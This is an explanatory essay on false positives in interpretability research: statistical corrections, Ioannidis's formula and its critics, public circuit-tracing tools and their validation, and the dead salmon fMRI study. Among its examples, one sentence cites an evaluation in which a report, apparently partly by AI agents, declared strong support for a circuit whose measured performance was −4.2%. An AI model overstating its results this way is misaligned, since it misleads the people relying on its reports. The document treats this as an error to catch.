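# False discoveries in interpretability research when anyone can use the tools

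## Mechanistic claims, false positives and the effect of many analysts

Interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that studies how neural networks produce their outputs. A neural network is a large mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. A training procedure changes the weights until the outputs are good. Because no one writes the network's rules by hand, even its makers usually cannot point to the part that does a given job. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for those parts and try to state which step of the computation each one carries out.

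Interpretability research, like brain imaging, often involves measuring thousands of quantities at once in a system that nobody fully understands, then looking for the few that correlate with some behaviour. Such searches have produced false positives in both fields. Interpretability is the younger field, and the number of people who can take part is rising fast because tools for tracing a model's computation are now free and run in a web browser, and AI agents can operate them. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, describe the field as highly accessible to people with few resources, but also warn that studies of uncertain quality could overwhelm it.

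More analysts will almost certainly produce more false claims. It is harder to say whether a larger share of all claims will be false. The usual way of thinking about that question comes from a dispute in medicine that began in 2005.

### The parts of a language model and the tools for examining them

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a score to every token that could come next. Most language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers. Each position in the text has its own long list of numbers, called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to through two kinds of component. Attention heads copy information from one position to another, and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers transform the information at a single position. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers still use to test many of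 their methods, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads in each. A model's activity is the set of numbers its components produce for a given input. Anyone who has the weights can record all of this activity exactly and overwrite any part of it, which neuroscientists cannot do with a brain.

The simplest tool is a probe, a small classifier that an analyst trains on the model's activity to predict some property of the text, such as whether a film review is favourable. A successful probe shows that the activity contains this information, but not whether the model uses it.

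Single neurons are hard to interpret because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network trained to represent the model's activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Each feature is a direction in the activity that researchers take to represent a concept. Analysts label the features, often by reading the texts on which each one is most active. A transcoder is a similar sparse network that stands in for one of the model's layers, trained to reproduce the layer's output from its input.

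Activation patching tests whether a component has a causal effect on a model's output. The analyst runs the model on two inputs that differ in one respect, inserts the component's activity from one run into the other, and measures how much the output changes. Circuit discovery does this for many components and keeps the ones with large effects. The result is a circuit, a subset of components and connections said to produce the behaviour. A circuit's faithfulness is how closely it reproduces the full model's behaviour when run alone. Exact patching requires two runs of the model for every connection and every input, so many researchers estimate the effects with a faster approximation. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) found in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* that this approximation adds noise. An attribution graph gives a similar account for a single prompt, as a diagram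 of which features influenced other features and the output.

### What a mechanistic claim says, and what would make it false

The natural next word after "Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" is "Mary". On this task, called indirect object identification (IOI), GPT-2 small scores the right name above the wrong one in 99.3% of sentences. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) explained this behaviour with a circuit of 26 attention heads that together find the names in the sentence, discard the one that occurs twice and output the one that is left. In their account, some heads detect that "John" has appeared before. Others pass this information to the last group, the name mover heads, which therefore ignore "John" and copy "Mary" to the output.

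A mechanistic claim states that particular internal parts of a model carry out a particular step of its computation. One example is "The name mover heads copy names to the output", which has several implications that experiments can test. If it is true, the heads should copy names in general, and they do. In a test on individual names, the copied name was among the five top-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Removing the heads should also severely reduce the model's performance, but Wang and colleagues were surprised to find that the score gap between the two names fell by only 5%. Other heads, which do not normally move the name to the output, did so instead. The model can therefore do the task without the name movers, which is consistent with the claim that they copy names when they are present.

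They also predicted that if the model works by detecting the repeated name, it should make more mistakes when a passage repeats both names. The model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time when a sentence about Mary was added, compared with 0.4% when a sentence about John was added in the same place.

The whole IOI circuit recovered 87% of the model's score gap when everything outside it was held at average values. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) applied a stricter standard to six published circuits, including this one. It tested whether the circuit and the full model are equally likely to outperform each other on a random input, whether the rest of the model retains anything useful for the task once the circuit is removed, and whether the circuit contains unnecessary connections. The IOI circuit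 failed all three tests. But the paper also found that the published circuits were far from random pieces of the network, so a claim can be informative even if it isn't exactly true.

### False positives

A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, the assumption that there is no effect, for example that a feature is unrelated to the tone of a review. The p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. By convention, many fields call a result "significant" when the p-value is below 0.05. An analyst who keeps to that threshold will get a false positive in 5% of the cases where there is no effect. This false positive rate is called α. The false negative rate, β, is the share of real effects that the test misses, and the power of the test is 1 − β. A test with a power of 0.8 detects four out of five real effects.

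Interpretability researchers can also implement their null hypothesis as a null model, a comparison system known to lack the mechanism in question. The usual choice is the same network with random weights, which has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper on the field's statistics, argues that researchers should routinely test their findings against such models.

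A 5% false-positive rate is tolerable for one test, but it produces too many false positives across thousands of tests. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) uses an SAE with 32,768 features for one layer of a small model. If none of these features were related to sentiment, testing each at the 0.05 level would still flag about 1,640. One remedy is to control the family-wise error rate, the chance of at least one false positive across all the tests. The Bonferroni correction does this by dividing the significance threshold by the number of tests. Here that gives a threshold of about 0.0000015, which will miss many real effects. The other remedy is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported findings that are false. This allows a few false findings in order to detect more real effects.

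Enkhbayar tested the 512 most active features by giving each one a synthetic twin, which has the same correlations with the other features but no connection of its own to the sentiment labels. A classifier then receives originals and twins together, and the number of twins that score higher than their originals indicates how many of the apparent discoveries are due to chance. At a false discovery rate of 10%, 129 features survived. Enkhbayar concludes that the other three quarters are noise or spurious correlation, which seems too strong, since a feature can also fail because the test lacked power. The test also measures only association with the labels, so it doesn't show that the model uses the 129 features that passed.

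Bad luck of this kind is the easiest source of false claims to deal with, because fresh data will usually expose it. A biased method is worse because repeating the experiment repeats the error. For example, the altered prompt in a patching experiment may push the model's activity into a range that never occurs in normal use, and some component will then look important every time. An analyst who reports a successful probe as proof that the model uses a concept makes a similar mistake, and more data will only make the probe look better.

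Some claims fit all the evidence but have rivals that fit it equally well, which statisticians call a failure of identifiability. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network to compute XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, small enough for them to list every possible circuit. They found 85 circuits that reproduced the behaviour perfectly, and each had on average 535.8 consistent readings of which logical operations its neurons perform. Choosing the sparsest circuit still left more than one explanation. In somewhat larger networks the number of explanations grew, and no network had only one circuit with only one reading.

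These are toy networks, and Méloux and colleagues grant that large language models may differ, though they think someone would have to show why. They also give the pragmatic reply that if an explanation lets people predict and control the model, it may not matter that other explanations would work equally well. That seems right for control, but it does not justify saying "the model does it this way", which is how researchers usually phrase mechanistic claims. Peer review does not reliably resolve such cases either. Lan and colleagues describe two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory accounts of one mechanism. A third study later showed that both were partly right and that their methods had made them impossible to compare.

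### Many teams and one question

In *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, Ioannidis (2005) calculated the expected share of positive findings that are true. It depends on α, β and the prior odds R, which is the number of true hypotheses for each false one among those that a field tests. If R is 0.1, a set of 1,100 hypotheses contains 100 true ones and 1,000 false ones. A team that tests them all with a power of 0.8 and an α of 0.05 would expect positive results for 80 of the true hypotheses and 50 of the false ones, so 80 of its 130 positive findings, or about 62%, would be true.

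Now let n teams test every hypothesis independently, and suppose that the world hears of a hypothesis as soon as any one of them gets a positive result. A true hypothesis goes unclaimed only if all n teams miss it, which has probability β^n, so somebody claims it with probability 1 − β^n. A false one goes unclaimed only if all n teams correctly find nothing, which has probability (1 − α)^n, so somebody claims it with probability 1 − (1 − α)^n. There are R true hypotheses for each false one, and the share of claims that are true is therefore R(1 − β^n) divided by the sum of R(1 − β^n) and 1 − (1 − α)^n. Multiplied out, this is Ioannidis's formula:

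R(1 − β^n) / (R + 1 − (1 − α)^n − Rβ^n)

| Teams | True hypotheses claimed (of 100) | False hypotheses claimed (of 1,000) | Share of claims that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 50 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 100 | 401 | 0.20 |
| 50 | 100 | 923 | 0.10 |

The first team has already found most of the true hypotheses. Later teams can add at most 20 more true ones, but up to 950 false ones. With fifty teams, the share of positive findings that are true is 0.10, barely above the 0.09 expected before any study was run.

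The calculation so far assumes that every team is unbiased, so its false positives arise by chance alone. Ioannidis handled bias separately, with a term u for the proportion of otherwise negative analyses that are reported as findings. If u is 0.3, a single team claims 86 of the true hypotheses and 335 of the false ones, and the share of true claims is again 0.20. One analyst who reports three in ten negative results as positive lowers that share about as much as ten unbiased analysts whose negative results go unreported.

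An independent check removes most of the false claims. A claim from the ten-team case has a 0.20 chance of being true. If all 501 such claims go through one fresh test with the same power and threshold, 80 true claims and 20 false ones will pass, so a claim that passes has a 0.80 chance of being true. But if the person checking reruns the original code on the original data, or applies the same faulty method to new data, whatever produced the false positives will produce them again. All 501 claims will pass, and the chance that each is true will stay at 0.20.

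### The replies to Ioannidis

Ioannidis's formula led him to the corollary that the hotter a field is, the less likely its findings are to be true. Goodman and Greenland (2007), in *Assessing the unreliability of the medical literature*, accepted the calculation but called the corollary a fallacy. A team's positive result is no less likely to be true because other teams are testing the same hypotheses. If ten teams each tested all 1,100 hypotheses, they would get 800 true positives and 500 false ones, so the share that is true would still be 0.62. The figure of 0.20 applies to a reader who knows only that at least one team got a positive result. A reader who sees all ten results can judge a hypothesis much better, because a true one will typically have eight positive tests and a false one none or one, so a single positive alongside nine negatives comes close to refuting the hypothesis.

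Ioannidis (2007), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False: Author's Reply to Goodman and Greenland*, answered that his figures had always been for at least one positive study among several. He wrote that having many teams does harm when they work secretly and chase significance, but brings real progress when they publish everything. The two sides are closer on this point than their tone suggests. Having many analysts is harmful when negative results stay hidden, so anyone applying the formula to a field has to ask how many negative results are hidden there.

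Goodman and Greenland also objected to Ioannidis's assumptions. His calculation treats every p-value below 0.05 alike, as evidence that multiplies the odds of a hypothesis by 16 (power of 0.8 divided by α of 0.05). They calculated that a p-value of exactly 0.05 multiplies the odds by only 2.7, and one of 0.001 by 99. They also thought the bias term was too blunt, because it groups fraud with the much milder practice of playing up a secondary outcome. Setting bias at 30% cuts the factor of 16 to 2.6. If most hypotheses are assumed to be improbable and no study can raise their odds by much, the calculation will classify most findings as false whatever the studies show. Goodman and Greenland agreed that the medical literature contains more false findings than many readers suspect, but denied that anyone had proved that more than half are false.

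Ioannidis replied that observed rates of refutation match his estimates better when those estimates include bias. Neves, Tan and Amaral (2022), in *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?*, addressed a different complaint, that real effects come in all sizes and do not divide into true and false. They simulated several distributions of effect sizes and got similar answers. Ioannidis's figure for a well-powered exploratory study in epidemiology was 20%, and theirs was between 17% and 20%. But their simulations keep his assumptions about bias and prior odds, so they do not settle the argument with Goodman and Greenland.

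Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007) gave the most useful reply for a practising researcher in *Most Published Research Findings Are False—But a Little Replication Goes a Long Way*. They calculated the probability that a hypothesis is true given at least r positive studies out of n, rather than at least one. With R at 0.1 and ten studies, three or more positive results make the hypothesis 90% likely to be true at a power of 0.8, and 74% likely even at a power of 0.2. For a very unlikely hypothesis, with R at 0.0001, three positives out of ten leave the probability below 1%, and it takes eight to reach 70%. The number of positives required also rises with the number of studies. At R of 0.1, a 70% probability takes three positives among ten studies and six among fifty. Moonesinghe and colleagues assumed unbiased studies of identical design, and they warned that much of what passes for replication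 is looser corroboration, which can become selective reporting.

### Where the formula fits interpretability badly

Medical teams recruit their own patients, so one team's sampling errors don't affect another's. Interpretability analysts often study the same model with the same weights, and may well use the same public SAE and standard prompts. Running a model twice on one prompt produces the same activity both times, so ten analysts who all do this are effectively one analyst. If they shared every error, the right value of n would be 1 and the share of true claims would stay at 0.62, but a claim with ten confirmations would be no safer than a claim with none. Most real cases presumably lie somewhere between fully shared and fully independent errors. Using new prompts provides a new random sample, but it doesn't correct errors that come from the shared SAE or method.

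Many interpretability claims also involve no significance test. Feature labels based on top examples and stories based on attribution graphs have no p-values. Méloux and colleagues (2026) remark that researchers seldom report uncertainty estimates for circuits. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026), an evaluation of interpretability research that includes reports by AI agents, lists missing statistical significance as the most common consistency failure. In one case, a report declared strong support for a circuit whose measured performance was −4.2%.

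Here, α can still mean the rate at which analysts, applying their usual standards, would report a mechanism that is absent. That rate need not be 0.05. If it were 0.3, only 21% of claims would be true even with a single analyst. An analyst can measure the rate with a null model, by running the whole procedure on a network with random weights and counting how often it produces a presentable result.

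When researchers do run tests, the standard null hypothesis of no effect may be the wrong one. Burns, Thomason and Tansey (2020) point out in *Interpreting Black Box Models via Hypothesis Testing* that a dense network's output is a fixed function of all its inputs. Changing any input feature therefore changes the output, if only slightly, and the hypothesis of exactly no effect is always false. The same should hold for most internal components, so an analyst with enough prompts could find nearly all of them "significant". Burns and colleagues instead test whether a feature matters more than a plausible but uninformative substitute would. This is a better question, but the answer depends on which substitute the analyst chooses.

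Replication is also less useful when more than one explanation fits. In the XOR network, all 85 circuits match the full model perfectly, and they would still match it if a second team tested them on the same function. A new test can raise the probability that a claim is true from 0.20 to 0.80 by filtering out chance results, but it can't distinguish between explanations that make the same predictions.

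The formula describes many teams working on one question, but people with free tools may each study a different one. If every newcomer picks a different prompt and a different behaviour, n is 1 for each question, and the number of false claims grows but their share does not. The share of claims that are true would still fall if the newcomers chose less likely hypotheses. Somebody who tests one attention head because of earlier work may start with good odds, but somebody who browses tens of thousands of features for an interesting one does not. With R at 0.001, fewer than 2 in 100 positive results from a single analyst are true. The share of true claims would also fall if newcomers applied looser standards, or tried a dozen prompts and posted only the one that made a good picture.

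## Public circuit tracing and the claims its users make

Since May 2025, a free tool has let anyone make attribution graphs quickly, so a user can try a dozen prompts and post the best graph. The tool grew out of two papers that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published in March of that year. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) set out a method for making the graphs, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. Because Haiku's weights are private, outsiders could look at the published graphs but not make their own.

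### From two papers to a public website

On 29 May 2025 Anthropic released circuit-tracer, a library that makes the same kind of graph for models with public weights. Two members of Anthropic's fellowship programme, Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, developed it, according to the company's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025). Decode Research built it into Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the features inside models. Anthropic asked the public to help find interesting circuits and supplied some graphs that its researchers had not yet analysed.

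Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) write in *circuit-tracer* that they wanted to make circuit tracing accessible regardless of a user's technical experience or computing resources. Earlier software needed a dataset and a performance measure to find a circuit, but theirs needs only one prompt. Small models run on Google Colab's free processors, and on Neuronpedia the user only has to type a sentence and press a button.

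Users had generated almost 5,000 graphs by 13 June, according to Lin's *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* (2025). In August *The Circuit Analysis Research Landscape* (2025), a review of the method by Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from five organisations, put the total at over 7,000. Users therefore made roughly 5,000 graphs in the first two weeks and 2,000 in the next eight, which looks more like a rush of curiosity than steady growth. The totals presumably include many tutorial exercises, and they don't show how many people made the graphs or how many graphs led to a published claim.

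The tools have improved since then. In August 2025, Neuronpedia let users run interventions from the web page and added a second model, Qwen3-4B (Lin, 2025, *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*). The 2026 *circuit-tracer* documentation lists transcoders for models with up to 27 billion weights. In April 2026, Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) introduced graphs that also explain attention, for one small model, in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*. They wrote that getting started on interpretability research often takes "a few dollars and a well-crafted prompt", because AI models can now do much of the work.

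A varied group of people uses the method. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) builds a graph for each step of a model's written reasoning, and *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the method to models that process images. Lin and colleagues also feature a tool by Michael Kenney, whose background is in the physical sciences and machine learning. The tool uses a technique from systems biology to search attribution graphs for recurring patterns.

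### Making a graph, step by step

Tracing a prompt requires transcoders that have been trained for the model. Ameisen and colleagues prefer cross-layer transcoders to per-layer ones. Each cross-layer feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the outputs of that MLP layer and all later ones. Replacing the MLP layers with the transcoders gives a replacement model. For an 18-layer research model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test used only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence, so easy cases did not inflate the figure.

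A transcoder can match a layer's output without computing it in the same way, and a graph built from it will then accurately describe the transcoder's mechanism but not the model's. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders produce a chain of seven steps, all of them Copenhagen features. Cross-layer transcoders collapse the same chain into features in the first layer. A user counting the steps in the model's reasoning would therefore get a different number from each type of transcoder. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the original model does contain the chain, the cross-layer graphs they prefer hide it.

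The software next adapts the replacement model to one prompt. It runs the original model on that prompt and freezes the attention patterns, which determine how much each position draws on earlier ones. Wherever the transcoders fail to reproduce an MLP layer's output, the software adds an error node equal to the difference. These error nodes guarantee that the corrected replacement gives the same output as the original, so the match is not evidence for the explanation.

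Freezing attention can leave the most interesting part of the computation out of the graph. When Haiku is asked what year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B, it answers "B". The graph traces this answer to features that respond to the letter B in the list of options, but doesn't show how the model recognised 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues found many cases in which this gap made their graphs essentially useless. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) introduced a way to add attention to the graphs. The attention-aware graphs on Neuronpedia, which rely on work by the group OpenMOSS, show which pairs of features lead the model to attend from one position to another.

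Error nodes cause a different problem because they have no inputs, so any path that reaches one stops there. The researchers could not trace why Haiku refused a malware request written in scrambled spelling, because nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. The replacement score measures this problem as the share of influence on the output that runs from the input words through features rather than from error nodes. For one prompt, the score was 0.61 with cross-layer transcoders and 0.37 with per-layer ones. A user who reads only the labelled nodes can easily give an explanation that looks complete but covers a minority of the computation.

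With attention frozen and transcoders in place of the MLP layers, the direct effect of one feature on another is linear, so the software can calculate it exactly. The edge from a source feature s to a target feature t has the weight

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

where a(s) is the activity of the source on this prompt and w(s→t) is its direct effect per unit of activity. The edges entering a feature add up to its total input. To find indirect effects, the software takes the size of each edge, ignoring its sign, and scales the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. If N is the resulting table of weights, then

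B = N + N² + N³ + … = (I − N)⁻¹ − I

gives the influence of every node on every other over paths of all lengths (I is the identity matrix). A two-step path with scaled weights of 0.5 and 0.4, for example, contributes 0.2.

These numbers are exact for the corrected replacement model on this one prompt, but users may want to make broader claims. *The Circuit Analysis Research Landscape* compares a graph to an execution trace, which can show how a model adds 57 and 39 but not how it adds in general. When Ameisen and colleagues collected twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", no feature was active on all of them. A user with only one of those prompts might have reported finding "the feature for saying 'during'". The graphs also leave out inactive features by default, although a model may give an answer because something has suppressed a feature that would have prevented it.

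A full graph can have millions of edges, so the software prunes it, keeping the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output. The user chooses how much influence to keep. Ameisen and colleagues show how this choice affects the graph for one prompt, in which the model completes an acronym. Their completeness score is more lenient than the replacement score because it gives partial credit for nodes whose inputs are only partly explained.

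| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

The 27-node graph is far easier to read than the 236-node one, but it is also much more likely to be missing a competing path. If a user lowers the threshold until the graph makes sense, the graph is clear partly because of the threshold the user chose.

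The user then names the features and groups similar ones. Even experts get labels wrong. Ameisen and colleagues thought one feature represented sums ending in 5, when it actually represented "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9". They discovered the error only because they could check every two-digit addition, and they ask how much worse the problem must be when features represent dozens of shades of refusal. On Neuronpedia, a language model writes the default labels. One feature that predicts the digit 8 was labelled "citation numbers" until Lin introduced a new labelling method, which labelled it "say 8".

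Grouping also involves judgement. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate it, but no method could produce all the groups they needed. Their simplified diagrams leave out features they considered necessary but boring, and they deliberately did not measure how much of the behaviour the remaining parts explain. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) automates the grouping, which reduces the labour.

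Finally, the user can test the story by changing the activity of a group of features in the original model. Only this step checks the graph against that model, but it has many settings, including the strength of the change and the range of layers. Ameisen and colleagues typically try a range of layers and use the one with the largest effect. If a wrong story had a 5% chance of passing at each setting, and the settings were independent, it would have a 64% chance of passing at one or more of twenty. Neighbouring settings are not independent, so the real figure would be lower, but a reader who sees only the successful setting cannot tell how much lower.

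Partial success is also easy to mistake for confirmation. When the researchers suppressed the features for "ends in 6" in the problem 36 + 59, Haiku confidently answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 in the last digit. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for "ends in 9" should have produced 92, but Haiku answered 91. Someone who had run only the first test would have had a more convincing story, but the researchers reported both results and advised readers to take such numerology with a grain of salt.

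### From Dallas to Austin

The best-known attribution graph is for the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". The model might work out that Dallas is in Texas and then retrieve the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin. Lindsey and colleagues sorted the features in the graph into groups with names such as "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". They found a path from Dallas through Texas to Austin and a direct path from Dallas to Austin, so they claim that two-step reasoning takes place alongside a shortcut.

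They named and grouped the features before running any interventions, so they could not adjust the labels to fit the results. Suppressing the Dallas group reduced the activity of the Texas group but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "say a capital" made the model give answers that were not capitals. They then made a second graph with Oakland in place of Dallas and took the California features from it. When they substituted these for the Texas features in the original prompt, the model answered "Sacramento".

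Hanna and colleagues repeated the exercise on Gemma-2 2B, a small Google model with public weights. In the annotated graph that they link to, "Texas" is a group of six features in layers 4 to 20. They multiplied the activity of the Texas features by −4 and that of the California features by 10, over layers 16 to 21, which they chose as late enough for all the altered features to have an effect. "Austin" had led with a probability of 0.441. After the change "Sacramento" led with 0.303, followed by "San" with 0.112 and "Austin" with 0.087. (The paper gives these probabilities for a slightly different wording, "The state containing Dallas has its capital in".)

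Turning up California features tenfold might raise the probability of any Californian place name, and the "San" in second place may be a sign of this. But Sacramento is a much less common name than San Francisco or Los Angeles, so the request for a capital evidently still mattered. The result is good evidence that something representing the state affects the answer. It does not show how much of the normal answer comes through this route and how much through the shortcut, because the intervention pushes the features far outside their usual range.

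The labels in this example are less settled than the diagram suggests. The annotated Gemma graph puts feature 5943 of layer 21 in a group called "capital cities / say a capital city". A feature with the same layer and number appears in Lin's account of automatic labelling. The old method labelled it as a mix of locations, political words and code, and the new method labelled it "cities". If the feature responds to cities in general, it can't be what restricts the answer to capitals.

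Neuronpedia users can now run the test. When Lin suppressed the Texas group there, the model answered "Albany", the capital of New York, and when he added a California feature, it answered "Sacramento". He called the suppression results strong evidence but not proof. Readers can easily miss that caution when someone shares only the picture.

### Tests of the graphs against the models

Lindsey and colleagues write that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They describe their published examples as success cases and a biased sample, and they did not preregister hypotheses or compare results blind. That fraction measures how often experts felt that they had learned something, not whether the graphs were true. A newcomer with similar luck would go through about four prompts for each one worth showing, and people who want something to post have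 a reason to settle sooner.

Ameisen and colleagues tested the graphs by comparing one feature's influence on another in the graph with the effect of removing the first feature from the original model. The rank correlation was 0.72, so a graph is a good way to choose what to test next, but many individual edges could still be wrong. They also applied the same disturbance to the original model and the replacement model. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean identical directions). The discrepancies grew over the following layers, and the errors in the size of the effects could become very large. Claims about long chains of features are therefore much less secure than claims about neighbouring ones.

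*DifFRACT* (2026) applies the method to an image generator. It explains that such tests have to use the original model because an experiment on the replacement model agrees with the graph by definition. It removed single features from the original model and found that its graphs were about as accurate as those for language models.

Another approach is to trace a behaviour already explained by other means. The interpretability company Goodfire did this for GPT-2 small in *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*. Earlier research had found neurons that help the model complete "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year, by suppressing years before the first date and promoting those after it. Goodfire's graph for this prompt contained features that promote large numbers, but some of the most influential features hardly depended on the first date. One would promote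 62 even if the war had begun in 1790. A different feature had an effect only when the first date ended in 11, and one ranked 14th of 137 in influence favoured smaller numbers, which is wrong for the task.

The example texts and the measured effects of several features also disagreed. From its top examples, the most influential feature seemed to pick out the later of several dates, but its measured effect was to favor numbers above 60 in general. Goodfire could not explain the difference and suggested that combining several prompts might give a cleaner circuit. The older explanation could also be incomplete, so the comparison doesn't prove that the graph is wrong. But a user who read only the example texts would have reported a neat mechanism that the measurements don't support.

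In *Circuit-Diff*, Friedman and Song (2026) used circuit-tracer to compare graphs of Gemma-2 2B before and after they edited its weights to make it give a false answer, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. They looked for features that had become active after the edit. Over 500 edits, about 94% of the nodes in the edited graphs were newly active. They then measured how much activity shifted on prompts about other subjects, whose answers the edit should not affect, and kept only the nodes that moved by more than the 99th percentile of those shifts. This left 14%. Without that baseline, a user comparing two graphs by eye could have found a plausible explanation for almost any feature.

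They also tested the selected features in the unedited model, on 24 of the edits. Activating the top 5% together raised the new answer's score by 9.98, compared with 5.90 for the same number of features chosen by their influence in the ordinary graph. The two selections suppressed the old answer about equally well (−42.4 and −41.3), and the ordinary ranking did better when Friedman and Song applied their baseline. So influential features in a graph do tend to affect the model's answers, at least in groups. Single features rarely changed the answer much, and the figures use the best intervention setting for each group.

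Nobody appears to have measured how often the claims users draw from their graphs are false. Existing tests cover features and edges, mostly in graphs that specialists made, and a correct edge can still be part of a false explanation. To estimate the error rate, someone would have to take a random sample of users' annotated graphs, derive a prediction about new prompts from each, and test the predictions on the original models.

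### What a stranger can check

Openness has made claims easier to check as well as to make. A link to a Neuronpedia graph stores the chosen features with their groups and labels, so a reader who doubts that six features represent Texas can open all six. Everyone has the same weights, so two people who disagree can be sure they are studying the same model. Gemma-2 2B has three public sets of transcoders, one per-layer and two cross-layer, and a sceptic can trace the same prompt with each. Readers outside Anthropic can't make any of these checks on a claim about Haiku, so they have to take it largely on trust.

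EleutherAI and Goodfire have done some of this checking by writing their own versions of the method. *The Circuit Analysis Research Landscape* reports that the replications reproduced many of the original findings, along with some uninterpretable components and missing pieces. Users can also commit to a test that could prove their claim false. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* describes how Hanna and Ameisen did this in a study of whether models plan their rhymes. They required that a feature represent the rhyming word before the model writes it, and that this feature affect which word the model writes.

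The useful checks change something, such as the prompt or the set of transcoders. They take minutes, but somebody has to want to do them, and other people have to be able to find the results. Lin and colleagues complain that the outputs of easily produced research are neither organised nor easy to find. They have started a public index that anyone can contribute to, and they promote a volunteer's software for replicating papers.

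Failed attempts are harder to find than successful ones. When the tool launched, Neuronpedia's public menus showed graphs from the original paper and the library by default, and users had to ask to have theirs included. A prompt that produced an unclear graph will usually leave nothing for a reader to see, so the negative results that Ioannidis and his critics both wanted published stay hidden. Neuronpedia counts the graphs people generate, and it could perhaps show beside each shared graph how many others its maker had generated first.

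## A dead salmon and untrained networks: findings where there is nothing to find

A good way to learn how often a method produces false findings is to use it where there is nothing to find. Neuroscientists did this in 2009 with a dead salmon, and interpretability researchers now do it with networks that have random weights. Both tests produced findings. A standard statistical correction removed all of the findings in the salmon, but many of those in random networks remain after any such correction because they are not accidents of sampling.

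### The salmon scan

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen, which accompany neural activity. The scanner divides the scanned volume into small cubes called voxels and records a signal from each one every few seconds. To find the regions involved in a task, analysts test whether each voxel's signal differs between the task and rest. A typical human scan has about 130,000 voxels, about 60,000 of them in the brain.

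Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) ran this kind of study on a single dead Atlantic salmon. They reported it first on a poster and then in a journal article, both called *Neural Correlates of Interspecies Perspective Taking in the Post-Mortem Atlantic Salmon*. While scanning the fish, they showed it photographs of people in social situations, with rest periods in between, and asked it what emotion each person must have been feeling. The poster mentions 15 photographs and the article 48, but both describe the same test and report the same main result.

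The search covered 8,064 voxels. A voxel counted as active if its signal was higher during the photographs than at rest, with a p-value below 0.001, and if it belonged to a group of at least three such voxels. Sixteen voxels met these criteria, including a cluster in the brain cavity and, according to the article, a smaller one in the spinal column.

Sixteen of the 8,064 voxels had p-values below 0.001, when chance alone would produce about eight. Neighbouring voxels share much of their noise, and Bennett and colleagues had also smoothed the images, as analysts usually do. False positives therefore come in clumps, and sixteen voxels may amount to only one or two chance events. The team also did not correct for the similarity between successive images, which can make p-values too small. When they controlled either the false discovery rate or the family-wise error rate, no voxels remained at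 0.05 or at 0.25.

Many researchers skipped this correction. Bennett and colleagues checked the fMRI studies that five journals published in 2008, and their counts add up to 143 of 490 studies (29%) without a correction. At one conference poster session, only 9 of 42 researchers had corrected. All the major analysis packages offered the option, so the team suspected that researchers skipped it because they did not want to risk losing their results. Some researchers corrected only certain comparisons, depending on how each had come out.

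### Two ways to correct

The Bonferroni correction runs each of m tests at a threshold of α/m, which keeps the chance of any false positive to at most α. It works because the probability that at least one of several events happens is never greater than the sum of their probabilities. This holds however the tests are related. When they are strongly correlated, as tests on neighbouring voxels are, the sum greatly overstates the risk and the threshold is stricter than it needs to be.

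Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, introduced the usual alternative. The analyst sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, chooses a tolerable false discovery rate q, and finds the largest i for which

p(i) ≤ (i/m) × q

where p(i) is the i-th smallest p-value. That result and all those with smaller p-values count as discoveries. The reasoning is that a threshold of t should let through at most about m × t false positives. If R results pass, the false share is at most roughly m × t / R, and the procedure picks the most lenient threshold that keeps this estimate at or below q. Benjamini and Hochberg proved that it works for independent tests.

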